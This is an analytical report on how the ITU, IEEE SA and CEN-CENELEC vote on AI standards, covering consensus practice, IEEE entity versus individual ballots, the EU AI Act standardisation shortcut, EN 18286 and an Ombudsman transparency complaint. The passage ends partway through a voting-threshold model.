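The conference ran from 9 to 27 November, with more than 3,000 delegates. Of the 194 member states, 179 attended and 158 signed the Final Acts, the document that collects the conference's decisions, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. The number of signatures does not measure support for the AI decisions, because states sign the Final Acts as a whole. A delegation may also fail to sign because it left early or lacked the authority.

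The final wording on AI is not public. The ITU posted provisional Final Acts on 27 November but limited access to authorised users. The public therefore cannot tell whether the conference amended Resolution 214, kept it unchanged, or accepted any part of the American proposal.

The ITU's own summary, *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026), lists promoting the "secure and interoperable use of AI technologies" first among the agreed priorities. The conference also agreed to support international AI standards and best practices for more efficient and resilient ICTs, and to help developing countries build skills. Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026) likewise lists AI among the subjects on which governments agreed, along with the ITU's first resolution on lunar exploration.

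The summary uses "AI" rather than "super intelligence", which suggests that the ITU did not generally adopt the American change of term. Its support for AI standards also goes beyond Resolution 214, whose instructions to the ITU do not mention standards. However, the standards in the summary are still meant to improve networks, as they were in 2022 and 2024. Security and interoperability are among the least contested aims in the field, and an interoperability standard can stop at level 1.

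The summary's item on AI does not mention governance, ethics or regulation. This is only weak evidence that the American prohibition succeeded, because the 2022 resolution did not mention those topics either, and a press summary would be an unlikely place to announce a restriction.

CircleID reported that the ITU also did not explain in its closing announcement how the conference had resolved disputes over the internet. Before the conference, governments had submitted competing proposals on internet addresses and on the International Telecommunication Regulations, a treaty on cross-border telecommunications. Some wanted to reopen treaty negotiations and others wanted to end the review process.

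In the elections, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American, won a second term as secretary-general unopposed, and Seizo Onoe of Japan kept his post as director of standardization. The United States and China both won seats on the 48-member Council, but Russia did not. Writing before the conference ended, Alexander (2026) judged in *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling* that open battles over internet governance between democracies and authoritarian states appeared to be fading. She is a former senior US official on internet policy and regards the outcome as an American success. Her account also means that an American held the ITU's top job while the United States was trying to restrict what that office could do on AI.

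### Why governments avoid a vote

The conference chair, Ahmad bin Abdulla AlMuslemani, described the outcome as consensus on strategic decisions. The rules do not require consensus, and a conference can instead vote. Each state has one vote, and a resolution needs the support of more than half of the delegations present and voting. A majority in Doha could in principle have adopted or defeated the American text despite objections.

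Governments have good reasons not to force a vote, because the ITU depends on its members to carry out its decisions and outvoted members can refuse. In 2012, a world conference in Dubai tried to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations. Disagreements over the internet split the delegations, and only 89 of the 144 with the right to sign did so that day. The United States and many of its allies stayed out of the treaty. The Internet Society, which supports the open development of the internet, cited these divisions when it opposed new treaty negotiations before Doha.

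Funding also discourages formal votes. Member states choose how much to pay into the ITU's budget from a scale of amounts, so one that pays a lot can cut its payment after losing an important vote. The agenda encourages bargaining too, because with 287 written contributions to settle in three weeks, a delegation that gives way on one resolution can expect something in return on another, while formal votes would use up time and goodwill.

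In UN practice, a text passes by consensus if nobody formally objects, as Hill observed. If governments cannot agree on changes to a resolution, the old version normally stays in force, so objecting is most useful to a government that prefers the existing text. The United States Council for International Business (USCIB) gave an example from Bucharest in 2022, where American negotiators prevented more ambitious changes to the resolution on internet protocol networks. USCIB considered the existing resolution broad and flexible enough.

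This practice makes the 2022 AI mandate hard for either side to change. Governments that want the ITU to take on AI safety in general need the United States to agree, and the United States needs nearly everyone else to accept a ban. If neither side gave way in Doha, Resolution 214 would remain in force until at least the next conference, due in 2030. The governments that wrote the first text would then keep an advantage for years, and the United States would be held to wording it had helped to draft.

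Consensus also tends to produce wording that each side can read differently. A government that wants a small ITU can read "within its mandate and core competencies" as barring the staff from doing anything new, while one that wants a larger role can argue that safe networks have always been part of the mandate. The disagreement then moves from the conference to the secretariat and the study groups, which have to decide whether the wording covers a particular test or guideline. In a study group that uses the traditional process, the objecting government has a second chance to block that test or guideline.

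Consensus decision-making does not fully explain why the ITU's AI mandate is narrow. The ITU's field is telecommunications, and other organisations were already developing AI standards when governments wrote Resolution 214. Even the Asia-Pacific governments, which wanted more, limited their AI safety proposal to telecommunications and ICTs. A majority vote might have produced stronger language about safety in networks, but these texts give little reason to think it would have produced a general AI safety standard.

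## How does IEEE vote when members are people or companies?

Countries have no vote at IEEE SA, which runs two kinds of project. In an individual project, each person has one vote and acts on their own "qualifications and experience", according to IEEE SA's *Standards Board Bylaws*. In an entity project, each organisation has one vote, and its representative may vote as the organisation instructs. Companies, universities, non-profits and government agencies all count as entities, so a state can take part through an agency, which has the same single vote as a sole trader.

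### From proposal to draft

Every project belongs to a standards committee, usually part of one of IEEE's technical societies. The committee files a project authorisation request, which sets the scope and specifies whether people or organisations will vote, before anyone has settled what the standard will require. NesCom, a panel of the IEEE SA Standards Board, reviews the request, and the Board decides whether to approve it. An authorisation lasts four years, and the Board can extend it.

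A working group then writes the text. Anyone can join an individual project's working group without a fee, although its officers must be members. In an entity project, only organisations that pay for membership can vote, and three are enough to keep the project valid. A member may send a paid consultant who discloses the arrangement, and outside experts may attend up to three meetings without a vote, according to IEEE SA's *The Entity Standards Development Process FAQs*.

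Other organisations can observe an entity group but have had no right to see its drafts. In December 2025 the Board's procedures committee recommended letting observers request them, subject to the working group's approval (IEEE SA, 2026).

This difference worried the IEEE SSIT Standards Committee (2025), which oversees several of IEEE's ethics standards and belongs to its society on the social implications of technology. In March 2025 the committee considered its first entity project, on modelling structures along emergency corridors in disasters. Members pointed out that community and environmental representatives would typically have no vote. The proposers agreed to seek these groups' input, and the committee approved the project by seven votes to one.

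### How the ballot works

When the draft is ready, IEEE SA invites interested people or organisations to form a balloting group, which closes once voting starts. Its members need not have worked on the draft. In an individual ballot, people who are not IEEE SA members can pay a fee to vote on a single standard. IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual* sets these conditions:

| Condition | Rule |
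|---|---|
| Size | At least 5 organisations in an entity ballot; individual ballots should have at least 10 people |
| Balance | No interest category, such as producers or users, may exceed one-third of the group |
| Return | 75% of the group must return a ballot, counting abstentions |
| Abstentions | Must stay below 30% of returned ballots |
| Approval | At least 75% of the votes that count must be in favour |

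The approval rate leaves out abstentions and negative votes without comments. Suppose 75 people in a group of 100 return ballots and 22 of them abstain. If 40 of the remaining 53 approve, the draft passes with 75.5% approval. Drafts can have trouble meeting the return rule. IEEE working group notes show that in June 2022, a draft on AI software interfaces had a return rate of only 42% shortly before its first ballot was due to close. It became a standard later that year.

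Under the balance rule, one interest cannot pass a standard alone, but it can still block one. If producers fill a third of the group and all vote no with comments, approval cannot exceed 67%. If a party dominates the process, which includes using superior strength to hold up a project, the Board can count that party's votes as one.

The working group, or part of it, answers every comment and must make a reasonable attempt to resolve the negative ones. It may reject a comment if it explains why. Unresolved objections then go back to the whole balloting group in a recirculation ballot of at least ten days. The group receives each objector's name, exact comment and the reply, along with any substantive changes to the draft, and any member can change their vote. New negative comments within the permitted scope require another round.

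Once a draft reaches 75% approval, comments must concern only text that has changed, text affected by the changes, or points still in dispute. If the drafters of the refusals standard cut the limit from 98% to 90%, balloters can object to the new figure, but the group may set aside a new complaint about an unchanged definition. If the group judges all of a voter's comments out of scope, it may ask for the vote to count as a negative without comment, which excludes it from the approval rate.

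A draft that keeps its 75% approval goes to RevCom, the Board's review panel, with the remaining negative votes and the replies. The Board then needs 75% of its members present to approve it. It reviews whether the group followed the procedure and considered the objections. Nobody can appeal to the Board over a technical decision, or on ethical grounds alone, so an expert who lost the 98% limit in the ballot could not use an appeal to the Board to restore it.

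### The same experts, two results

Suppose 36 experts vote on the refusals standard with the 98% limit. Six chatbot developers, all of which oppose the limit, employ two of the experts each. Six banks and hospitals that use chatbots also employ two each. The other 12 experts, in the general-interest category, are six academics from different universities and six people with no affiliation.

| Interest category | Individual ballot | Entity ballot |
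|---|---|---|
| Producers | 4 yes, 8 no | 0 yes, 6 no |
| Users | 12 yes, 0 no | 6 yes, 0 no |
| General interest | 12 yes, 0 no | 6 yes, 0 no |
| Total | 28 yes, 8 no: 78%, passes | 12 yes, 6 no: 67%, fails |

Four engineers disagree with their employers. They can vote their own views in an individual ballot, but not when they vote as their employers instruct. The six unaffiliated experts have no vote when the members are companies.

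Entity voting can also pass a draft that individual voting would reject. Suppose two developers employ four of the engineers each and oppose the limit, while the other four developers employ one each and accept it. Two unaffiliated experts also vote no because they think the prompts are out of date. The individual ballot has 26 votes in favour and 10 against, and fails at 72%. In the entity ballot, the two developers have two votes out of 18, and the draft passes with 89%. Entity voting therefore reduces the influence of a large company with many experts, but increases that of a company whose own engineers would vote against its position.

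### What the 7000 series requires

IEEE's best-known AI ethics standards are numbered in the 7000s. IEEE 7000, on building ethical values into systems, took five years from authorisation in June 2016 to approval in June 2021. Its vice-chair, Sarah Spiekermann, a professor at Vienna University of Economics and Business, described the work in *What to Expect From IEEE 7000* (Technology and Society, 2022). The group started from her textbook, and she wrote the first draft in 2017. At some point 154 experts took part, 34 of them as working group members, including engineers, philosophers, theologians and consultants. They answered more than a thousand comments over three ballots. Seventy-seven people cast ballots, and 93% approved.

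IEEE 7000 sets out five processes. An organisation studies the context in which people will use a system, identifies and ranks the values at stake, turns them into requirements, designs the system according to the risks, and manages information so that others can follow its reasoning. A chatbot company would have to ask who a bad refusal might harm and record how it responded, but the standard does not set a refusal rate.

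IEEE 7001 is more specific. It defines five levels of transparency for each group of stakeholders, from minimally acceptable to stringent, according to IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*. The groups include users, bystanders, certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers. Three IEEE societies, covering vehicles, transport systems and robotics, sponsored the work. IEEE (2021) calls the levels "measurable, testable", and they describe properties of the system itself, so IEEE 7001 comes closest to a performance limit, although a designer can still aim for the lowest level.

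IEEE 7003, on algorithmic bias, reached the Board in December 2024. Researchers at Horizon, a digital research institute at the University of Nottingham, had served as chair and secretary of its working group, according to Horizon's *IEEE P70003 standard on algorithmic bias is published*. Gerlinde Weger was chair by the end. The standard centres on a "Bias Profile" and, according to IEEE (2025), covers criteria for choosing validation data, the limits within which an algorithm should operate, and ways to manage users' expectations. These are mainly process requirements.

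Volunteers did much of this work, and the group was sometimes short of people. In June 2022, the IEEE P7003 Working Group could not approve its agenda because too few voting members attended (IEEE P7003 Working Group, 2022). In November, the section on human factors still needed someone to rewrite it (IEEE P7003 Working Group, *P7003 Draft Minutes*, 2022).

Later additions are mostly no stricter:

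| Standard | Subject | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7000-2021 | Ethical values in system design | 2 |
| IEEE 7001-2021 | Transparency of autonomous systems | 4, but the designer can choose how high to aim |
| IEEE 7003-2024 | Algorithmic bias | 2 |
| IEEE 7014-2024 | Emulated empathy in AI | 2 |
| IEEE 7012-2025 | Machine-readable privacy terms | 1 |
| IEEE 7014.1-2026 | Emulated empathy in general-purpose AI partners | None: recommendations only |

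The ratings for 7012 and 7014 are tentative because they rest on each standard's title and a short summary. IEEE's *PARs Under Development* lists the chairs of these later groups, including the writer Doc Searls for 7012 and Andrew McStay of Bangor University for 7014.1. Both began as individual projects, since their committee had never used the entity method before March 2025. IEEE 7015, which joined the series in 2026, covers people's AI skills rather than how systems behave.

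### Where the tests are

Two months after it approved 7003, the Board approved IEEE 3198, a standard for evaluating the fairness of machine learning. It specifies metrics, how to calculate them, and the conditions and procedures for running the tests (IEEE, 2025). It covers almost the same subject as 7003 but reaches level 3. Its chair, Qing An, is listed under Alibaba in IEEE's published membership list for its AI standards committee. In November 2022 the 7003 group noted a suggestion from the 3198 side that their work did not overlap, and thought this unlikely.

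IEEE's public record does not give the type of ballot for IEEE 3198, so we can't use it to tell whether companies or individuals write stricter texts. *Active PARs*, the IEEE AI committee's list of current projects, labels each project as entity or individual, which allows a broader comparison. In autumn 2026 it listed 73 projects, of which 48 were entity and 25 were individual.

The entity projects include many tests. P3157 recommends ways to test computer vision models for vulnerabilities, P3777 would set metrics and evaluation protocols for AI agents, and P3796 would impose pass/fail thresholds on vision systems that inspect household appliances. P3796 reaches level 4, but for product quality. Individual projects cover more of the subjects that AI safety researchers worry about. P3395 addresses malicious use and "rogue" AI, and P3462 recommends safeguards against child sexual abuse material.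 However, P3395 offers a strategy for reducing risk and describes its applications only "in general". Exceptions include P3419, an individual project on evaluating language models, including their safety, and P3511, an entity project on managing the risks of generative AI.

These scopes are statements of intent, and many of the drafts may change. Still, the scopes suggest that ballot type is associated more with a standard's subject than with its level. Companies have practical reasons to want a shared test of a product they buy or sell. Individuals can raise a problem that no company wants to sponsor, but they sometimes lack the data, staff or laboratories to turn it into a test.

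An entity ballot can also involve little scrutiny. T&D World's *NEETRAC Examines Implications of IEEE Entity Standards for North American Utilities* gives an example from the power industry. Members of NEETRAC, a Georgia Tech consortium of North American utilities and equipment makers, joined other engineers in sending 79 comments on a draft test for power-line fittings. Only one other balloter commented, and only once. NEETRAC has a stake, since its members compete with some of the organisations behind such standards, but five voting organisations are a small group for a document that carries the same IEEE label as one with 77 balloters.

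### Who uses the standards

Little public evidence shows how many companies follow the 7000 series. The strongest sign of uptake is that SC 7, the JTC 1 subcommittee for software engineering, adopted IEEE 7000 through a fast-track agreement between ISO and IEEE. The text became ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000 in 2022. Case studies of the 2018 draft show that the method can be applied, but not that companies use it routinely. The law firm DLA Piper published *Landmark AI framework sets new standard for tackling algorithmic bias* (2025) within two weeks of the release of IEEE 7003, which is evidence of attention. The main standards in the series are free to download, so price is unlikely to be the obstacle.

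### Committed authors or absent opponents?

The individual method gave committed people influence over the 7000 series. Spiekermann could bring her own framework to the group and see it through to approval, whereas an expert usually needs a national body's nomination to join an ISO working group. IEEE 7001 is the best evidence that a group of individual members can write a strict standard, since it defines graded results for the system and not just steps for the company.

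The other standards support this reading less well. The 7000 group decided early not to focus its standard mainly on AI, and built it on an existing systems engineering process. That choice of scope explains why 7000 stops at level 2, and Spiekermann does not suggest that anyone voted to remove a test from it.

A more sceptical explanation is that the texts passed easily because companies did not have to follow them. A firm that would have fought a binding rule on transparency had no need to join the ballot on 7001. Attendance at the March 2025 meeting fits this explanation, since six of the 11 voting members present had no affiliation and none of the others represented a large AI developer. But that was a meeting of the supervising committee, not a balloting group. The lists of balloters would be better evidence, and IEEE SA will supply their names, affiliations and interest categories once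 a standard has been approved. If the lists for 7000 and 7001 included many engineers from large developers, the sceptical explanation would be much weaker.

The sceptical explanation also accounts for less than it seems to. Companies are equally free to ignore ISO standards and IEEE's entity standards, so that freedom cannot explain why the standards differ. Low uptake could have other causes, such as the work of consulting stakeholders or the appeal of ISO/IEC 42001, for which companies can get a certificate to show customers. Apart from 7001, the series also contains few strict requirements to explain.

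The two explanations lead to different predictions about what would happen if a standard gained force. Suppose a government required 7001's higher transparency levels in its AI contracts, and IEEE then opened the standard for revision. If 7001 is strict because its authors were committed, the levels should survive. If it is strict because it had no opponents, developers' engineers would join the balloting group, and if they made up a third of its members, they could block any revision that kept the levels.

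## What changes when a European standards vote has legal effect?

A vote in CEN binds the national standards bodies, which have to adopt the approved text as a national standard and withdraw any of their own that conflict with it. The vote has no legal effect on companies by itself. They gain the presumption of conformity only when the European Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal. The prospect of that citation affects every earlier stage. The Commission chooses the subjects and the deadline, fewer countries can decide the result, and officials check the drafts before anyone votes.

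### From request to citation

The European Commission made its first request for AI standards, M/593, in 2023, before the EU adopted the AI Act. In 2025 it replaced that request with M/613, which follows the final Act and covers high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to select staff. CEN and CENELEC must report on their progress every six months, including on how smaller firms and civil society groups take part.

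In each organisation, a Technical Board with one delegate per member oversees the work. CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026) sets out most of the steps below.

| Step | Who decides | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission issues it, and the Technical Boards accept or refuse it | Weighted vote |
| Drafting | Experts in JTC 21's working groups, then the committee | Consensus, or a majority of members if consensus fails |
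| Public enquiry | National bodies vote, and anyone in a member country can comment | 12 weeks, or 16 if a member asks in advance |
| Formal vote | National bodies | 8 weeks, with no changes to the text |
| Assessment and citation | The Commission | It can refuse to cite the standard |

If an enquiry shows no consensus, JTC 21 can hold a second one. If the second also shows none, the committee has to drop the project or consider a different type of document.

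Members also accept a "standstill", which bars a national body from publishing a standard that could prejudice the result of a European project while it is under way. Once the European standard is adopted, national standards may not add requirements within its scope. If CEN adopted the refusals standard with a 90% limit, the French national body could not publish a French version with 98%. ISO does not restrict its members this way, so countries that want a strict requirement have more to lose in a European vote than in an ISO one.

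### Counting countries and people

A joint committee's drafts follow the voting rules of whichever organisation leads the project. In CEN, a draft has to pass two tests:

- at least 55% of the votes are in favour
- the countries in favour have at least 65% of the population of all the countries that voted

Abstentions do not count. For work the Commission has requested, CEN applies both tests twice, first to all 34 members and then to the 29 from the European Economic Area (EEA), which are the EU countries, Norway and Iceland.

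Suppose all 34 members vote on the refusals standard with its 98% limit, and only Germany, France and Italy oppose it.

| Count | Votes in favour | Population in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All members | 31 of 34 (91%) | 417 of 628 million (66.4%) | Passes |
| EEA members | 26 of 29 (90%) | 245 of 456 million (53.7%) | Fails |

CEN calls this result "pending". Under CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy*, JTC 21 would have two weeks to discuss it before the matter went to the Technical Board. If the Board could not agree, its EEA members would decide by weighted vote. The draft would fail unless at least one of the three countries changed its position.

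The same votes would produce a different result in CENELEC, which requires a simple majority of votes and 71% of the weighted votes. Each country has a fixed weight, from 3 for Malta to 29 for Germany. Without Germany, France and Italy, which hold 87 of the 333 EEA weights, the draft would still pass with 74%. JTC 21 can move a project from one organisation to the other by simple majority if it thinks the content calls for it. A procedural decision could therefore determine whether the 98% limit is adopted, although there is no sign that JTC 21 has used the option for this purpose.

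Large countries have the most power to block a draft in CEN. If all EEA members vote, Germany and France together have 33% of the population, just short of a blocking minority, but they can block a draft if Austria joins them. If Spain abstains, they can block it alone, because the share of the population in favour falls to 63%. The 14 smallest members can also block a draft with only 9% of the population, because the other 15 cast just 52% of the votes.

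### Five countries that cannot decide

CEN and CENELEC count the votes twice because Regulation (EU) 2022/2480 allows only national bodies from the EEA to take the final decisions on work that the Commission has requested. These decisions include whether to accept a request, start a project, or adopt, revise or withdraw a standard. The Technical Boards agreed unanimously on how to apply the regulation, and the new count covers decisions launched from 10 July 2023 (CEN-CENELEC, 2023).

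The rule excludes the national bodies of the United Kingdom, Türkiye, Switzerland, Serbia and North Macedonia from the final decision. These countries have 27% of the combined population of CEN's member countries. They can still send experts, comment on drafts and vote, but their votes have little effect. In the example above, their support turned a defeat into a pending result, which gave the draft's supporters another chance to persuade the objectors.

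The five CEN members outside the EEA cannot stop a draft that the EEA members support, because CEN adopts a standard that passes the EEA count even if it fails the overall count. Only those of the five that voted for the standard then have to adopt it nationally. BSI, the UK member, could therefore supply the expert who writes the refusals standard and still be unable to defend the 98% limit in the vote.

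### The October 2025 shortcut

By autumn 2025, the standards were running late. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but slides in a Council of the EU document projected the first standards for the second half of that year. The reasons listed in the slides included technical complexity, the time needed to build consensus, and the arrival of many experts who had never drafted a standard.

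The Technical Boards' first step, on 30 September, was to postpone any new JTC 21 project without a direct link to the Commission's request, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce. They acknowledged that some of these projects met a market need. The pause was to last until the working groups had dealt with the enquiry comments on the requested standards.

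At a meeting from 14 to 16 October, the boards adopted a package of measures meant to deliver the standards by the end of 2026. They asked JTC 21 to set up small drafting groups of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups responsible for those drafts would then receive them "for information and final comments" before the public enquiry.

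The boards also allowed JTC 21 to publish a standard without a formal vote if the enquiry vote was positive. In that case, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, the committee would start preparing the next version immediately after publication and deal with the enquiry comments there.

CEN's ordinary rules let a committee skip the formal vote, but only if the enquiry vote is positive and the committee has accepted no technical changes. The committee first has to decide what to do about each comment. Under the October package, it could postpone the comments, leave the text unchanged and go straight to publication.

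This would change how a country should vote. Suppose the refusals standard goes to enquiry with a 90% limit, and several countries vote yes but ask for 98% in their comments. In the normal process, the committee would discuss the higher limit and, if it agreed, put the new text to a formal vote. With the shortcut, 90% could become the published limit, and the countries would have to wait until the revision to argue for 98%. A country that cared about the difference would need to vote no at the enquiry.

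Several leaders of JTC 21's projects objected within days. In a letter reported in MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025), they asked CEN and CENELEC to restore the consensus process. They argued that handing the drafts to selected experts broke the organisations' own rules and the core principles of standardisation. *Speed vs Safety* (2025), by the law firm CMS, reports that the measures affected drafts on trustworthiness, datasets and bias, and that some drafters expected the measures to do serious harm.

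CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, and that they had consulted their institutional partners and the EU-recognised organisations for consumers, workers, small firms and the environment. They added that the working groups would still see each draft and that the enquiry would remain open to everyone. According to ETUC, JTC 21's chair prepared an implementation plan that took the experts' concerns into account. At JTC 21's plenary in Copenhagen in November, Commission officials supported the acceleration and blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise.

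The package's defenders are right that national bodies kept their votes, since the enquiry ballot uses the same thresholds as the formal vote. The objectors' concern is the text that countries vote on, because the package gave a few experts more control over six drafts and everyone else fewer chances to change them. This matters most when a large majority would accept a weak form of a requirement but many members would like to strengthen it.

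In December 2025, ETUC reported that the working group on risk management had set aside contributions to a catalogue of AI risks so that it could finish the main text of its standard sooner. The group planned to return to them as a separate project in 2026. This is better evidence of how safety material leaves a draft than anything in the voting rules, because no country had to vote against the catalogue for it to be postponed.

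### How EN 18286 passed

EN 18286, on quality management systems, was the first AI Act standard to go through the process. It mostly sets process requirements. The working group agreed unanimously on the draft on 14 October 2025, the day the Technical Boards began the meeting at which they approved the shortcut. The enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, so JTC 21 could have used the shortcut if the vote was positive.

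The records show it held a formal vote instead. The catalogue entry for the standard, iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), lists the stage "Closure of Vote - Formal Approval" as completed on 11 June 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) also dates the approval to June. An eight-week ballot that closed on 11 June would have opened in mid-April.

The standard's description also changed after the enquiry. The draft applied to organisations that provide AI systems. The catalogue's summary of the final version adds that the standard is not specific to any sector and is primarily for organisations that put high-risk systems on the market or into service. If JTC 21 treated this or any other revision as a technical change, the ordinary rules required a formal vote. The public records do not show how each country voted.

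CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, according to the digital regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert. They announced its publication at the end of the month in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*. The standard gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission cited it in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

The process took 50 weeks from the start of the enquiry. About 20 of those weeks fell between the end of the enquiry and the end of the formal vote, which is roughly the time the shortcut could have saved. But EN 18286 is a weak test of whether JTC 21 would use the shortcut under pressure, because it was ahead of the other drafts and did not need the shortcut.

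### The drafts still to come

The other requested standards were at very different stages when ETUC described them in December 2025.

| Subject | Position in December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Working group reviewing more than 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions on the text |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | Enquiry planned for 23 January 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness | Enquiry planned for 11 February 2026 |
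| Cybersecurity | Full redraft under way after a Commission review |
| Datasets | Working draft expected around the end of the year, with more contributions needed |
| Bias | Working draft expected around the end of the year |
| Conformity assessment | Enquiry planned for February 2026 |

Two of the requested standards, on logging and cybersecurity, were still drafts in July 2026, the date of the Slovenian editions listed in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026) and *prEN 18282* (2026). The title of the logging draft now mentions only logging, so JTC 21 appears to have moved transparency and human oversight elsewhere. EN 18286 is the only standard from the request with a citation on record.

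Meanwhile, the EU postponed the deadline that had justified the shortcut. In November 2025 the Commission proposed tying the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and other support. The final law, the Digital Omnibus (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), instead set later dates. It took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the duties had been due to start.

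According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses that the AI Act itself lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Companies will therefore have had EN 18286 for more than 13 months before they need it. JTC 21 also has time to hold formal votes on the remaining drafts, and there is much less reason than in October 2025 to leave enquiry comments to a later version.

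The amendment also adds a duty for the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and other product laws together, according to the copy of the law in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

### What the Commission can do without a vote

Seven European Commission officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the unit that supervises compliance with the AI Act. They explain the law and comment on drafts but have no vote. The Commission described this role in reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission added that it may not interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the content meets the legal requirements.

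In practice, the Commission still has a lot of influence because it decides whether those requirements are met. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of detail of the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. After such a review of the cybersecurity draft, the Commission listed the changes it would need before it could cite the standard, and the drafting team began a full rewrite before any national body had voted on the text.

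At the Copenhagen meeting, the Commission said it would assess every requested standard before its enquiry, so countries would vote on texts that officials had already examined. A national body that wants to remove a test from a draft has to consider whether the Commission would still cite the standard without it.

The Commission's checklist favours specific requirements. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product's design and properties rather than the company's competence or resources. These criteria suit test requirements and performance limits better than they suit EN 18286, which supports the AI Act article requiring companies to have a quality management system. The wording of the law can therefore keep a standard focused on company processes even when the reviewers prefer tests.

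After the formal vote, the Commission can refuse to cite a standard that every country supported. It rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for the Act's quality management duty despite the standard's broad international approval. JTC 21 nevertheless sent ISO/IEC 42001 to enquiry in November 2025 for adoption as a European standard. Approval would make it a national standard across CEN's membership, but would not give companies a presumption of conformity with that duty. After the Commission cites a standard, a member state or the European Parliament can still object, and the Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

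If the standards fail, the Commission can write its own technical rules, known as common specifications, under Article 41 of the AI Act. Companies that follow them also gain a presumption of conformity. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it had no plans to write common specifications but might issue guidance to fill gaps caused by the delays. It said it would reconsider if it found the finished standards inadequate.

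In the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, Karen Yeung and her colleague Shaw argue that the Commission should use common specifications more readily, leading the work when a digital standard attracts significant political disagreement. This would put a public authority in charge of choices about fundamental rights. It would also take the final text away from national bodies, whose process the Commission itself values for reflecting technical knowledge and agreement between industry and other groups.

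### A complaint about secrecy

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying in the EU, argued that rules with this much legal effect need a more open process. In July 2025 it complained to the Ombudsman that the Commission was allowing private organisations to write part of EU law behind closed doors, and that a few large companies dominated the work. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committees' minutes, make consultants name their clients, and ensure a better balance of interests.

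The group relied on two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. In James Elliott Construction (2016), an Irish dispute over building materials, the Court held that a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal forms part of EU law. It also said the Commission had to monitor the drafting closely and check the final text. In Public.Resource.Org (2024), the Court found an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards, because people need to be able to read the law that affects them.

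The Commission accepted that it had to monitor the process but rejected most of the group's demands. It argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited, so the 2024 ruling does not cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. It also argued that disclosing these papers would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. The Commission said it had no list of experts' affiliations because the platform used by JTC 21 shows only which national body appointed each expert.

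It also refused to apply the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. In JTC 21, such a rule would exclude companies that provide AI systems and have much of the technical knowledge. This is a good argument against a ban on conflicts of interest but a much weaker one against disclosure, because an engineer could state who pays for their work and still take part.

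The Commission's reliance on CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct is also unconvincing. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the Commission cited the code as evidence that transparency was a principle of the process. In its later reply to the Ombudsman, it quoted another part of the code, under which participants may not reveal each other's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes.

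The European Ombudsman, Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September 2025 and asked to inspect the Commission's documents (Anjinho, 2025). She identified the main gap in the law in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She noted that the Court had ruled on finished standards but had not decided whether the public interest also extended to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

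The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the case summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. But the Ombudsman encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent, and made suggestions.

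The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to follow these suggestions. Her finding concerns the Commission's conduct, so it does not settle whether the public has a right to see JTC 21's papers. For now, anyone who obtains both the enquiry draft and the final text of a European standard can check whether a requirement became weaker between them, but usually cannot find out who asked for the change or why the committee agreed.

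## Do higher voting thresholds lead to weaker requirements?

Intuitively, higher voting thresholds should lead to weaker requirements, but economists who study standards bodies have given reasons to doubt some of the assumptions behind this view. The reasoning is that a draft that needs more votes has to win over countries that want less from it, and the easiest way to do that is to remove whatever they object to. If so, ITU-T, where one or two governments can stop a text, should produce the weakest safety requirements and CEN the strongest, with SC 42 in between.

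### A model with 30 countries

In a hypothetical committee, 30 P-members vote on the refusals standard, and nobody outside the committee votes. Each country has a ceiling, the highest of the four levels it will accept. It votes for any text up to its ceiling and would rather have no standard than a stricter one.

| Ceiling | Countries | Votes for a text at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, terms and interfaces | 10 | 30 |
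| Level 2, process requirement | 8 | 20 |
| Level 3, test requirement | 7 | 12 |
| Level 4, performance limit | 5 | 5 |

If a rule requires N votes and countries are ranked from the highest ceiling to the lowest, the strictest text that can pass matches the Nth country's ceiling. A higher threshold increases N, so this limit can only become weaker or stay the same.

| Rule | Yes votes needed if all 30 vote | Strictest text that can pass |
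|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 16 | Level 2 |
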